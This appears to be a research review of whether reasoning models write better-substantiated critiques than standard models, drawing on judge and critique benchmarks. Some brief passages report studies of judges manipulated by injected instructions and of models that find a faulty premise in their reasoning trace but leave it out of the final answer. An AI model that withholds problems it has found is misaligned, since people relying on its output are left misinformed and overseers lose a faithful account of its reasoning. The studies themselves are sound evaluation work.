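# Do reasoning models write better-substantiated critiques than standard language models, and is test-time reasoning the cause?

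## Reasoning models, critiques and the claim to be tested

A reasoning model is a large language model that its developer has trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A standard model, also called a non-reasoning or instruct model, answers without that trained phase. Both can write critiques, which are texts that judge a piece of work and give reasons. Reasoning models might be expected to back their criticisms with specific evidence more often because they work through the material first, an expectation that combines several claims. Most published comparisons of the two kinds of model measure how often the final judgement was right, rather than how well the criticisms behind it are supported.

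### How the two kinds of model answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, picking each using probabilities it computes from all the text so far. According to Bergmann's IBM explainer, *What is a reasoning model?*, a developer usually builds a standard chat model by training it to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tuning it on examples of good responses and on following instructions, and finally adjusting it towards the answers that people prefer. When asked to review a paper, such a model starts writing the review at once. If its first sentence says that the evaluation is weak, the rest of the review has to continue from that claim, whether or not it is true. *Thinking*, a documentation page for Anthropic's Claude models, describes this constraint as having to get everything right on the first try.

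Standard models can also show their working. Since 2022 users have known that adding "think step by step" to a request makes a model write out intermediate steps, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* suggests seeing the first reasoning models as a specialised extension of that trick. Reasoning models, however, are trained differently. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a simple maths problem. GPT-4o, the standard model, wrote out steps for a single approach and did not verify the result, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, tried several approaches and kept rechecking its work. This is only one example, but it fits the pattern the paper found across R1's output, in which the model states the problem, breaks it into parts, then re-examines its work repeatedly before giving a final answer.

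A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. Test-time reasoning is the reasoning a model does while answering, as opposed to what it learned in training. The distinction matters because training permanently changes the model's weights, so it can affect every answer, including those written without a trace.

### Training on answers that a program can check

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest version produced an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a base model that had learned only to predict text and gave it problems in maths, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and a program scored each one for accuracy (does the number match, does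 the code pass its tests) and for keeping to the format. The training algorithm then compared each output with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Suppose all 16 outputs keep to the format, 4 of them are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25, so each correct output has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct outputs more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the accuracy rewards are equal, so the question provides no training signal for accuracy.

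DeepSeek put no constraint on the reasoning itself. The traces still grew during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and began to include checks and alternative approaches. The model also suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

None of this training was in writing critiques. No program can check "the evaluation is weak" against an answer key, so if this kind of training improves critiques, it does so by transfer from maths and code. The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer, and Bergmann notes that rewarding final outcomes can reinforce flawed steps that happen to lead to the right answer.

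The publicly released DeepSeek-R1 received a good deal more training than R1-Zero. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others, then ran another round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety. So R1 differs from DeepSeek-V3, the standard model built on the same base, in much more than whether it reasons before answering.

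### From o1 to late 2026

OpenAI introduced the first widely known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking before answering. The same announcement also reports that human trainers compared anonymised responses from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, and preferred o1's by a large margin in data analysis, coding and maths, but not on some natural language tasks. This comparison is more relevant to critiques because reviewing a scientific paper requires both kinds of skill.

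OpenAI hid o1's raw traces and showed users a summary. DeepSeek-R1, which followed in January 2025, opened the subject to outside researchers because anyone could download its weights and read its traces. In an early study, Marjanović and colleagues found that each maths problem had a "sweet spot" of trace length, beyond which R1's accuracy fell substantially.

In February 2025, IBM's Granite 3.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced a third arrangement, the hybrid model, which has a single set of weights and lets the user switch thinking on or off. Other developers release separate standard and reasoning versions of a model. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, for example, comes in Instruct and Thinking variants. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for models that judge text and images, compares the two.

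By late 2026 the leading models are reasoning models, and many of them do not let users turn reasoning off. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among the models with no option to turn thinking off, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 lets users turn it off at all but the highest effort settings. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack the reasoning setting "none", which GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still have. Google does not let users disable thinking on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it warns that the "minimal" setting on some smaller Gemini models does not guarantee that thinking is off.

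The meaning of "standard model" has changed since 2024, when it meant something like GPT-4o, which had no reasoning phase. In recent comparisons it often means an instruct version of the reasoning model, or a hybrid model with thinking switched off, which has still been through reasoning training. A critique from a reasoning model may also have involved no test-time reasoning, because current Claude models determine for each request whether to think and how much, according to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*.

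A reader usually sees only the final answer, or at most a summary of the trace, so evidence that appears only in the trace does not help them. The final answer can omit problems that the model identified in its trace. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models object to faulty premises in requests for recommendations. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven models with reasoning enabled, the model identified the faulty premise in its trace but did not mention it in the final answer.

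### What a critique is made of

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, print a critique short enough to take apart. The problem concerns razors that come four to a pack at $4 a pack, on a buy-one-get-one-free offer. Heather has a $2 coupon and takes two packs. What does each razor cost? The answer under review charges her for both packs, subtracts the coupon to get $6, divides by eight razors and arrives at 75 cents. A language model wrote the critique, which has three parts:

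- The verdict is the final judgement, in this case "incorrect". In other critiques it may be a score or a preference for one text over another.
- The criticism is that the student overlooked the free second pack.
- The evidence is the offer stated in the problem, together with a corrected calculation: Heather pays $2 for eight razors, or 25 cents each.

A reader can check that evidence against the problem in a few seconds, although the critique contradicts itself by first saying that the student calculated the total cost correctly and then showing that the total was wrong. The critic was PaLM 2, a standard model from 2023, so a well-supported criticism does not require a reasoning model. Luo and colleagues scored critics by comparing the verdict with the known correctness of the answer, so a critic that wrote "incorrect" and blamed the coupon would have received the same score.

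Substantiation is the degree to which specific evidence supports the criticisms in a critique. For example, one reviewer of an imaginary paper might write, "The evaluation is weak," while another writes that Table 3 reports a gain of 0.5 percentage points on 200 test questions, which is a single question and too little to support the abstract's claim of a clear improvement. Both reviewers make the same criticism and may recommend the same decision, but only the second gives the authors evidence they can check, and dispute if the reviewer has misread the table.

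Many real criticisms fall between these two. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) quotes a model's criticism labelled "Lack of Theoretical Grounding". The model wrote that the introduction mentions process virtualization theory but "fails to provide a detailed theoretical grounding for the study", and that a more robust framework would strengthen the paper. This is more specific than "the theory is weak" because it names a theory and a place in the text. But it does not identify anything that the theory leaves unexplained, and much of it restates the label.

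### Three claims in one

The statement that reasoning models write better-substantiated critiques contains three claims, and any of them could hold without the next:

1. The frequency claim: reasoning models cite specific evidence for their criticisms more often than standard models do.
2. The quality claim: the evidence they cite is true and relevant to the criticism.
3. The causal claim: test-time reasoning produces the difference.

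A critique can be full of detailed evidence that is wrong. *SpeechCritic* (2026), a study of models that judge recorded speech, compared two judges trained in different ways, whose explanations averaged about 488 and 322 tokens. Human listeners preferred the longer explanations more often, and frequently said it was because they seemed grounded in evidence. Yet this preference appeared mainly in cases where at least one of the verdicts was wrong. The two judges don't represent a reasoning model and a standard model, so the result can't show which kind cites better evidence. But it shows that people can mistake detailed evidence for sound evidence, which is a problem for any study that asks readers to rate how well supported a critique seems.

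The causal claim can fail even if the other two hold, because reasoning models differ from standard ones in several ways. One difference is training. *SpeechCritic* also compared a judge trained only on examples with one that then went through reinforcement learning. Where the two gave identical verdicts, the second cited more specific and better-located evidence, although the reward had scored only its verdicts. Length may also contribute. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models' chains of thought were often two to five times as long as those of non-reasoning models. If some of that length carries over into the critique, it leaves more room for citations, whether good or bad. The effect of thinking may also depend on model size. In *Multi-Crit*, thinking helped small judges more than large ones, and at around 30 billion parameters it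 slightly lowered Qwen3-VL's performance on open-ended material. That benchmark measured how well the models judged and did not count their evidence, but it makes a uniform benefit from thinking look unlikely. Isolating the effect of thinking requires holding everything else fixed, for example by comparing one hybrid model's critiques with thinking on and off.

### Who depends on the answer

How much the three claims matter depends on what the critique is for. An LLM judge is a language model used to score or compare texts, often thousands at a time, and a developer who wants only a ranking may care about little beyond the verdict. The case for using reasoning models this way is fairly good. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found thinking models more accurate than their non-thinking counterparts. Giving a non-thinking model seven worked examples took 4.5 times as much computation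 as thinking did and produced less than half the improvement. Huang (2026), in *Reasoning Model Is Superior LLM-Judge, Yet Suffers from Biases*, also reports that reasoning models are better judges, with bias as the main exception.

A student whose answer is marked wrong needs to know which step failed, and a researcher whose paper is criticized needs to know which table to fix. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) describes how a shortage of reviewers, delays and uneven feedback have led to the use of language models in peer review, and cites evidence that the models' feedback can influence how human reviewers revise their reviews. An invented number in a model's critique could therefore reach an editor in a human reviewer's report.

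Developers also use critiques to improve and supervise other models. In *Critique-RL* (2025), adding even a basic trained critic raised a model's accuracy on a set of maths problems by 7.34 percentage points at 3 billion parameters and by 6.10 at 7 billion. The paper presents such critics as a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on work that people cannot easily check unaided. A supervisor may be unable to judge this work directly and so have to rely on the evidence in the critique. The quality claim therefore matters most for oversight, because false but specific evidence could do more harm than no evidence.

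Whether test-time reasoning causes the better evidence matters to buyers because Anthropic bills thinking tokens as output, even when the user never sees them. If the better evidence comes from training or from length alone, a buyer might get much the same critique from a model with thinking switched off, or by asking for a citation with every criticism.

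## Reasoning and standard models compared as judges and critics

Reasoning models usually reach the right verdict more often than standard models, and their advantage is largest on maths and code. Several exceptions involve DeepSeek-R1. Most of the studies ask a model which of two responses is better and count how often its choice matches a known label. A few have the model critique and then correct a solution, and count how many corrected answers are right. Neither method examines the evidence in the critique.

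### Four matched pairs

Huang compared four pairs of open-weight models as judges. Each pair consists of a reasoning model and a standard model that share a base model or series, but their later training differs, as with DeepSeek-R1 and V3.

Two of the tests measure general accuracy. RewardBench gives the judge a prompt and two responses, and covers chat, safety and reasoning. *JudgeBench* (2024) pairs a correct response with an incorrect one from the same model. Its correct responses average 562 tokens and its incorrect ones 561, so favouring the longer response doesn't help a judge. Two other tests are designed to mislead the judge. In LLMBar the worse response often looks polished but departs from the instruction, while in BiasBench it has some feature that judges tend to overrate. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each judge chose the better response, with the standard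 model's figure first.

| Standard → reasoning model | RewardBench | JudgeBench | LLMBar | BiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 89.74 → 91.18 | 84.19 → 80.48 | 76.49 → 79.00 | 81.25 → 65.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → QwQ-32B | 89.31 → 91.05 | 60.40 → 79.75 | 67.71 → 79.31 | 82.50 → 67.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Instruct → Thinking | 89.88 → 92.01 | 74.00 → 83.87 | 59.25 → 83.07 | 81.25 → 77.50 |
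| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, Instruct → Thinking | 88.96 → 92.90 | 79.45 → 82.42 | 64.55 → 77.55 | 80.00 → 75.00 |

All four reasoning models did better on RewardBench, though by less than four percentage points. On JudgeBench, the differences ranged from a gain of about 19 points for QwQ-32B to a loss of 3.7 for DeepSeek-R1. Huang found that the largest gains were in code and maths, and that R1 was weak on knowledge questions. Citing earlier work on hallucination, Huang suggests that R1's training makes it more likely to invent facts. If that is right, it matters more for critiques than for verdicts, because a critic that invents a fact may cite it as evidence against a correct answer.

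Huang also tested whether judges keep to the criterion they are given. The test uses HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored responses separately for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Huang selected pairs in which response A is better overall but response B is better on one quality. In one pair, the task is to write a Facebook headline for a $500,000 home in Seattle. A short headline wins overall, while a wordier response has the higher score for helpfulness. The judge compares each pair once overall and once on the single quality, and its reversal rate is

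$$RR = \frac{\text{pairs where it picks A overall and B on the single quality}}{\text{pairs where it picks A overall}}$$

A high rate means that the judge changes its verdict when the criterion changes. The reasoning model had the higher rate in every pair of models. R1, for example, scored 95.24% and V3 scored 87.80%. This ability is useful in a critic, because a reviewer asked only about a paper's statistics should not mark it down for its prose. But the rate excludes pairs of responses where the judge got the overall comparison wrong, and R1 made more of these errors, choosing the better response in 73.61% of cases against V3's 78.22%.

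The prompt for this test requires a short explanation before the verdict, so both kinds of model wrote short critiques, and the standard models had some room to reason before deciding. Huang scored only the verdicts, but the same outputs could have shown which kind of model pointed to specific passages more often.

In a final test, the responses contained instructions meant to manipulate the judge. Three of the four reasoning models resisted these instructions better on average than their standard counterparts. QwQ-32B did slightly worse than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an exception that Huang's summary of the results omits.

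### The bias towards length and concrete detail

BiasBench is the only test in the table on which all four reasoning models did worse. It comes from *OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024), which looked for patterns in the mistakes of LLM judges. The team then assembled 80 test pairs by hand, covering six kinds of bias. These include length bias and concreteness bias, the tendency to trust a response more because it contains specifics such as citations, numbers or technical terms.

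Huang suggests that reasoning judges assess a response metric by metric, and so give too much credit to one that does well on measures such as length or concreteness. The detailed results only partly support this. R1 trailed by 16 percentage points, or about 13 of the 80 pairs. The percentages imply that five of those pairs were on length, three on concreteness, and five on a bias that Huang's explanation does not mention, in which the judge prefers a response that continues the user's text to one that carries out the task. QwQ-32B trailed its standard counterpart by 12 pairs, three of them on concreteness. Concreteness therefore accounts for six of the two models' 25 pairs. The newer Qwen3 reasoning models trailed by only three and four pairs, which could easily be chance.

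A larger test gives a clearer picture of concreteness. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs of responses that people had already ranked. They had a language model strip the specifics out of the better response and add specifics to the worse one. A second model then checked that the better response was still better, which left 362 pairs for concreteness. The same procedure produced 291 pairs for length. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting:

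$$BSR = \frac{\text{verdicts right before the rewriting and wrong after it}}{\text{verdicts right before the rewriting}}$$

Concreteness led DeepSeek-R1 to reverse 10.0% of its correct verdicts and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini to reverse 5.6%. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a standard model, reversed only 1.4%. Length led to more reversals in all three models, at 22.5% for R1, 30.5% for o4-mini and 13.0% for Kimi-K2.

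Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning reduces bias in judges. Their reasoning models beat the weaker standard models, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, which reversed 45.5% of its correct verdicts when tested for concreteness bias. But Kimi-K2, a standard model, resisted length and concreteness bias better than R1 and o4-mini. Its overall score across 12 biases was about the same as theirs because the order of the responses swayed it much more easily. These results show that a standard model can resist concreteness bias well, but they don't show what thinking adds, because none of these models forms a matched pair.

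This bias concerns how a judge reacts to details in the work under review, not whether the judge offers details of its own. A model could fall for an invented citation and still write a critique full of accurate quotations. The two are connected, however. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes the harm of concreteness bias to judges that neglect whether the details are true, and a critic with this weakness would fail to criticise a false statistic. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the worse response claims that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90", which is false but looks precise because of the extra digits.

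An LLM judge may overrate how well a detailed critique is supported, as human readers can, and using a reasoning model as the judge would not reliably prevent this.

### PlanJudge

Huang proposes a remedy called PlanJudge, which needs no training. The judge first obtains an evaluation plan that separates the main criteria from the secondary ones, then follows the plan when comparing responses. The plan can come from guidance a person has written for that type of task, from the model, or from both.

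Huang tried PlanJudge on the two older pairs. With combined plans, R1's accuracy on BiasBench rose from 65.00% to 97.50% and V3's from 81.25% to 98.75%. QwQ-32B went from 67.50% to 95.00%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 82.50% to 93.59%. The gap between reasoning and standard models on BiasBench almost disappeared. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose for all four models, by 0.4 to 3.4 points.

The source of the plan made a large difference. When the models wrote their own plans, R1 and QwQ-32B each gained 16.25 points on BiasBench, which brought them roughly to the standard models' starting scores. V3 did not improve, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct lost 7.5 points. The standard models' gains came from plans that included the human guidance.

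That guidance reveals a lot about the tests. For RewardBench's safety questions, it describes the worse response as one that either refuses a harmless request because of a sensitive word or gives harmful help. A person reviewing new work would rarely know in advance what its faults looked like. PlanJudge also didn't improve every result, and R1's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions fell from 94.8% to 87.7%.

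Training can also reduce the biases. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on pairs in which the worse response had misleading features. The share of correct verdicts the model reversed fell from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training without those pairs.

PlanJudge shows how much a judge's behaviour depends on its instructions. A prompt closed a gap of 15 points or more between models that differ in how they reason. Similarly, a study that finds more evidence in one model's critiques than in another's might get a different result if both models were told to quote the passage they object to.

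### The same weights with thinking on and off

Hybrid models allow a tighter comparison than matched pairs, because the weights stay the same. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, using the same prompts with thinking on and off. Each model judged every pair of responses in both orders, so a preference for the first response could not raise its score.

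Thinking raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across the four categories from 79.1% to 89.7% and took 1.82 times as much computation. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 77.1% to 96.1%, and difficult chat questions, where it rose from 60.1% to 78.8%. On ordinary chat, where the model was already right 95.1% of the time, thinking added one percentage point. The smallest model gained almost nothing on difficult chat and remained below 50% even with thinking.

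Safety questions were the exception. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 87.7% with thinking, but 95.3% without thinking when the prompt included a rubric, a short list of what to look for. The gap was wider at 1.7 billion parameters, with 84.5% for the rubric and 71.7% for thinking. The smallest model did worse with the rubric than without it. The paper's explanation is that safety judgements depend on a policy, such as what counts as a proper refusal, and a model that thinks without a rubric has to infer the policy the rubric would state. Something similar probably applies to reviews of journal submissions or legal briefs, where the standards depend partly on convention.

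The study also tested whether judges prefer longer responses. It took questions with verifiable answers, had another model pad the rejected response, and measured how consistent the judge's verdicts were. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 83.48% for consistency with thinking and 73.86% without. This seems to contradict BiasBench, where reasoning models were more easily misled by length.

The two tests pose different problems, though. A judge can find the error in a padded maths answer by checking the working, but many BiasBench cases depend on what the user asked for and offer nothing to calculate. Consistency is also a different measure from accuracy, since a judge can be consistent and wrong. One study switched thinking on and off in a small hybrid model, while the other compared larger models with different training, so R1's losses on BiasBench might come from its training rather than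 from thinking. Running BiasBench on a hybrid model in both modes would help to separate the two.

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison of thinking on and off with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks, including JudgeBench. Thinking again helped most in maths and coding. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy. In the individual cases they read, thinking improved verdicts when the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step, and made no difference when the better response was obvious. It made verdicts worse when the judge widened the evaluation to include considerations irrelevant to the task.

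That last pattern is a reason to be careful about rating critiques by how much evidence they cite. A judge that brings in irrelevant considerations may well produce a longer critique with more citations, all accurate, and reach a worse verdict as a result. Zhang and colleagues respond by training a router, a program that decides case by case whether reasoning is worth the extra computation.

### Translations and summaries

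Reasoning models have a mixed record as judges of translations and summaries, which vary in quality but, unlike maths and code problems, don't have right answers that a judge can work out. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compares how closely reasoning and standard models' scores for translations and news summaries correlate with those of human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The translation and summary figures use different correlation measures, so they can be compared only within a row.

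| Task | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | GPT-4o-mini → o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, English–German | 0.490 → 0.364 | 0.410 → 0.577 |
| Translation, Hebrew–English | 0.394 → 0.398 | 0.435 → 0.421 |
| Translation, Chinese–English | 0.512 → 0.441 | 0.487 → 0.568 |
| Summaries, coherence | 0.462 → 0.381 | 0.321 → 0.482 |
| Summaries, consistency | 0.331 → 0.565 | 0.430 → 0.242 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.446 → 0.303 | 0.370 → 0.311 |
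| Summaries, fluency | 0.356 → 0.157 | 0.263 → 0.311 |

R1 trailed V3 on five of the seven measures and was nearly level with it on Hebrew–English translation. Its one clear win was on consistency, the measure closest to checking evidence, which tests whether the facts in a summary match the article. That win is weak evidence that reasoning helps a model compare claims with a source, because OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did much worse on consistency than GPT-4o-mini, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's outputs did much worse than its standard counterpart. The pairing of o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini is a guess, as OpenAI has not said how the two are related.

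Comparing o3-mini with itself at different reasoning-effort settings avoids that problem. On English–German translation, its scores' correlation with human scores rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high. Effort made practically no difference on summaries, so whether more test-time reasoning improves a judge can depend on the kind of text.

The translation task is closer to critique than the other judging tests because its prompt asks the model to list errors, classify them and rate their severity. In one trace, R1 quotes the German phrase "Statistiken Norwegens" as a mistranslation of the agency name "Statistics Norway", a specific criticism that a reader can check. In another, it finds two minor problems and exaggerates their severity. The dataset includes human annotations of where each translation's errors are, which could be used to check whether the errors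 the models listed were real, but Larionov and colleagues compared only the scores.

o3-mini tended to use more reasoning tokens on translations it rated poorly, with a correlation of −0.474 between tokens and score at high effort. Longer reasoning was also associated with smaller errors, but much more weakly, with a correlation of −0.118. A long trace from o3-mini is therefore better evidence that its score is low than that its score is accurate.

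### Right verdicts with poor critiques

All of these comparisons would be more informative about critiques if a right verdict usually came with a good critique. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) checked whether it does. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a standard model, critique student solutions to 100 maths problems. Graduate students in science and engineering then compared the critiques with the correct solutions.

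The verdict was right in 81.3% of cases, but 26.0% of all critiques combined a right verdict with an analysis that the students rated as low-quality. That is almost a third of the critiques with right verdicts. Some of these called a wrong solution wrong without finding the real error, and others approved a correct solution while objecting to one of its steps.

The study's overall share of good critiques, 69.9%, is probably too high, because the rating scheme counted a critique with a wrong verdict as poor only if its analysis contradicted the verdict. A critique that consistently approved a wrong solution would pass. The students rated 14.6% of the critiques as high in quality despite a wrong verdict. The 26% figure is still informative about right verdicts.

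A study that compares only verdicts can also miss effects of thinking on a model's reasons. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with thinking on and off. In every model, thinking changed the self-reported ethical framework more often than it changed the yes-or-no verdict. These results do not establish that the new reasons were better.

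Madur also found that the Claude model averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Two studies that both report results "with thinking on" may therefore have tested very different amounts of reasoning.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

Tang and colleagues built the RealCritic benchmark to avoid the problem with verdicts. In its closed-loop scoring, the model receives a problem and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The score is the share of corrected solutions with the right final answer.

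One of their examples concerns three people mowing lawns for two hours. Two of them take 48 minutes per lawn and the third takes 24. In the first solution, they mow 2.5, 2.5 and 5 lawns, and rounding each figure down gives a total of 9. According to the critique, the rounding is wrong because the three work together and part-mown lawns count towards the total. In the correction, adding their rates gives one lawn every 12 minutes, or 10 lawns in two hours. The criticism in this case is specific, its evidence is sound, and the correction follows from it.

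However, the benchmark gives credit only for the 10. A vague complaint about step 3 would have scored the same, as long as the model then solved the problem correctly. Tang and colleagues tried to discourage this shortcut with a prompt that requires the model to go through the solution step by step, name the first wrong step, and keep everything before it. Reviewers checked 100 of the outputs and found that 98% followed the required format. That makes it unlikely that many models skipped the critique, but it does not establish that the critique produced the repair.

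The benchmark has 2,093 problems from eight datasets, five in maths and three in science and general knowledge. A model reviews its own solution in self-critique and another model's in cross-critique, where about half the solutions are already correct. The figures are average percentages of correct answers.

| Model | First attempt | After self-critique | Cross-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
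| Mistral-Large-Instruct | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, was also the only one that improved its own answers on average, by 3.3 points. The five standard models lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points. They rarely fixed a wrong answer and often talked themselves out of a right one.

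The gain looks less impressive dataset by dataset. On College Math, o1-mini scored only 20.1% on its first attempts, while the standard models scored between 40.1% and 46.2%. Yet o1-mini had the best first-attempt score on the harder Olympiad problems, so it is unlikely to be half as good as the standard models at college maths. More likely, the scoring program failed to recognise many of its answers, perhaps because of how o1-mini wrote them. After self-critique, which imposes a detailed output format, its score rose to 44.1%, in line with the other models. Its score on the ARC science questions followed the same pattern, rising from an oddly low 68.1% to 87.5%.

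o1-mini's average gain falls from 3.3 points to 0.3 without College Math, and becomes a loss of 2.9 points without ARC as well. Not all of the gain is an artefact, since o1-mini also improved by 6.4 points on the Olympiad problems, where nothing looks wrong with its first attempts. Its average also includes losses of 23.1 points on GPQA and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM, two multiple-choice sets where every standard model also got worse. Format problems could have contributed to those losses too. The overall gain of 3.3 points is therefore a poor guide to how well o1-mini criticises its own work.

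The cross-critique result is more reliable because the first solutions come from other models, so o1-mini's own first attempts don't affect it. o1-mini scored 65.6%, against 55.1% for GPT-4o, the weakest standard model in this test. Its lead over the strongest, Mistral-Large-Instruct, was 4.6 points. A critic that approved every solution would score about 50%, so GPT-4o's critiques and corrections improved on that by only five points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, every critic scored below 50%, including o1-mini at 44.7%. Their corrections replaced more right answers with wrong ones than they fixed.

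Two features of the experiment favour o1-mini. The standard models were limited to 2,048 tokens per output, while o1-mini ran on its default settings. The critic also writes the correction, so a model that is better at solving the problems will score higher even if its critiques are no better. In addition, the standard models are not matched to o1-mini, so a difference in scale or training could explain the result as easily as test-time reasoning.

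In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), one model writes a critique without access to the correct answers, and another, Qwen3-8B, revises its answer in response. Qwen3-8B's results improved on every benchmark, most of all in maths, without further training. Because the model revising the answers stays the same, this design could allow a fair comparison between a reasoning critic and a standard one. However, the reported gains are over Qwen3-8B working without critiques, so they do not show whether a standard critic would have helped as much.

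*ReCrit* (2026) addresses a different weakness of closed-loop scores, which is that a model may change its answer simply because someone has questioned it. The paper separates such blind switching from corrections based on a reason. In one example, a model says that a cube-shaped molecule will produce three peaks in a carbon NMR spectrum. When the user asks it to verify its reasoning, without offering a hint, the model rechecks the molecule's symmetry, finds that it had merged distinct carbon positions, and corrects its answer to five. The reason it gives can be checked separately from the new answer, but a score based only on the final number would not distinguish this correction from a lucky switch.

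*Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) measures three stages of the critique loop separately: whether the reviewer detects an error, whether the solver takes up the critique, and whether the critique leads to a repair. On a hard maths benchmark, reviewers with higher precision did not reliably produce better results. The solver may sometimes have failed to take in a correct critique, and at other times may have taken it in but given more weight to its own reasoning. A low closed-loop score can therefore reflect a solver that does not act on sound critiques, rather than badly supported critiques.

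## Evidence in AI reviews of scientific papers

Peer review is a good setting for studying how well critiques are supported, because authors and editors can check each criticism against the sentence, table or figure it concerns. Nobody seems to have published a large study comparing how many well-supported criticisms the same hybrid model makes in its reviews with thinking on and off. Existing studies either compare models that differ in many ways or compare reasoning models with people.

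### References to figures, tables and equations

In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) come closest to counting the evidence in AI reviews. They had five models review 1,000 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, which produced 11,000 reviews. A program then counted how often each review referred to a particular part of the paper, such as a figure, table, section, equation or theorem.

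GPT-5 is the only clear reasoning model of the five. DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 12B and OpenReviewer, a small model fine-tuned on human reviews, are standard models. Qwen3.5-9B is a hybrid that can run with thinking on or off, so its result could belong to either group. The last column is calculated from the other two and adjusts for length.

| Reviewer | References per review | Tokens per review | References per 1,000 tokens |
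|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 2.26 | 532 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 637 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 898 | 0.8 |
| OpenReviewer | 2.77 | 678 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.47 | 1,449 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.96 | 1,120 | 4.4 |

GPT-5 made about three times as many references per review as DeepSeek-V3 or Gemma, which fits the claim that reasoning models cite evidence more often. But its reviews were more than twice as long as DeepSeek-V3's, and it made only about 30% more references than that model over the same amount of text. GPT-5 also listed more weaknesses, averaging 10.2 per review on the 2025 papers, compared with 4.3 for DeepSeek-V3. That is roughly one reference for every four weaknesses from GPT-5 and one for every five from DeepSeek-V3. These ratios are rough because the reference counts cover the whole review and all five years, but they suggest that GPT-5's individual criticisms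 were only slightly more likely to point to a place in the paper.

OpenReviewer made more references to the paper under review than GPT-5 did, in reviews less than half as long. It has only 8 billion parameters and no reasoning phase, so a model can learn from examples of human reviews to refer to the paper.

GPT-5's lead was clearer in mathematics. It discussed a specific equation or formal result in 75.8% of its reviews, compared with 28.6% of DeepSeek-V3's and 42.7% of human reviews. Training on maths problems may have carried over into reviewing, but length could also explain the difference, since a longer review has more chances to mention an equation.

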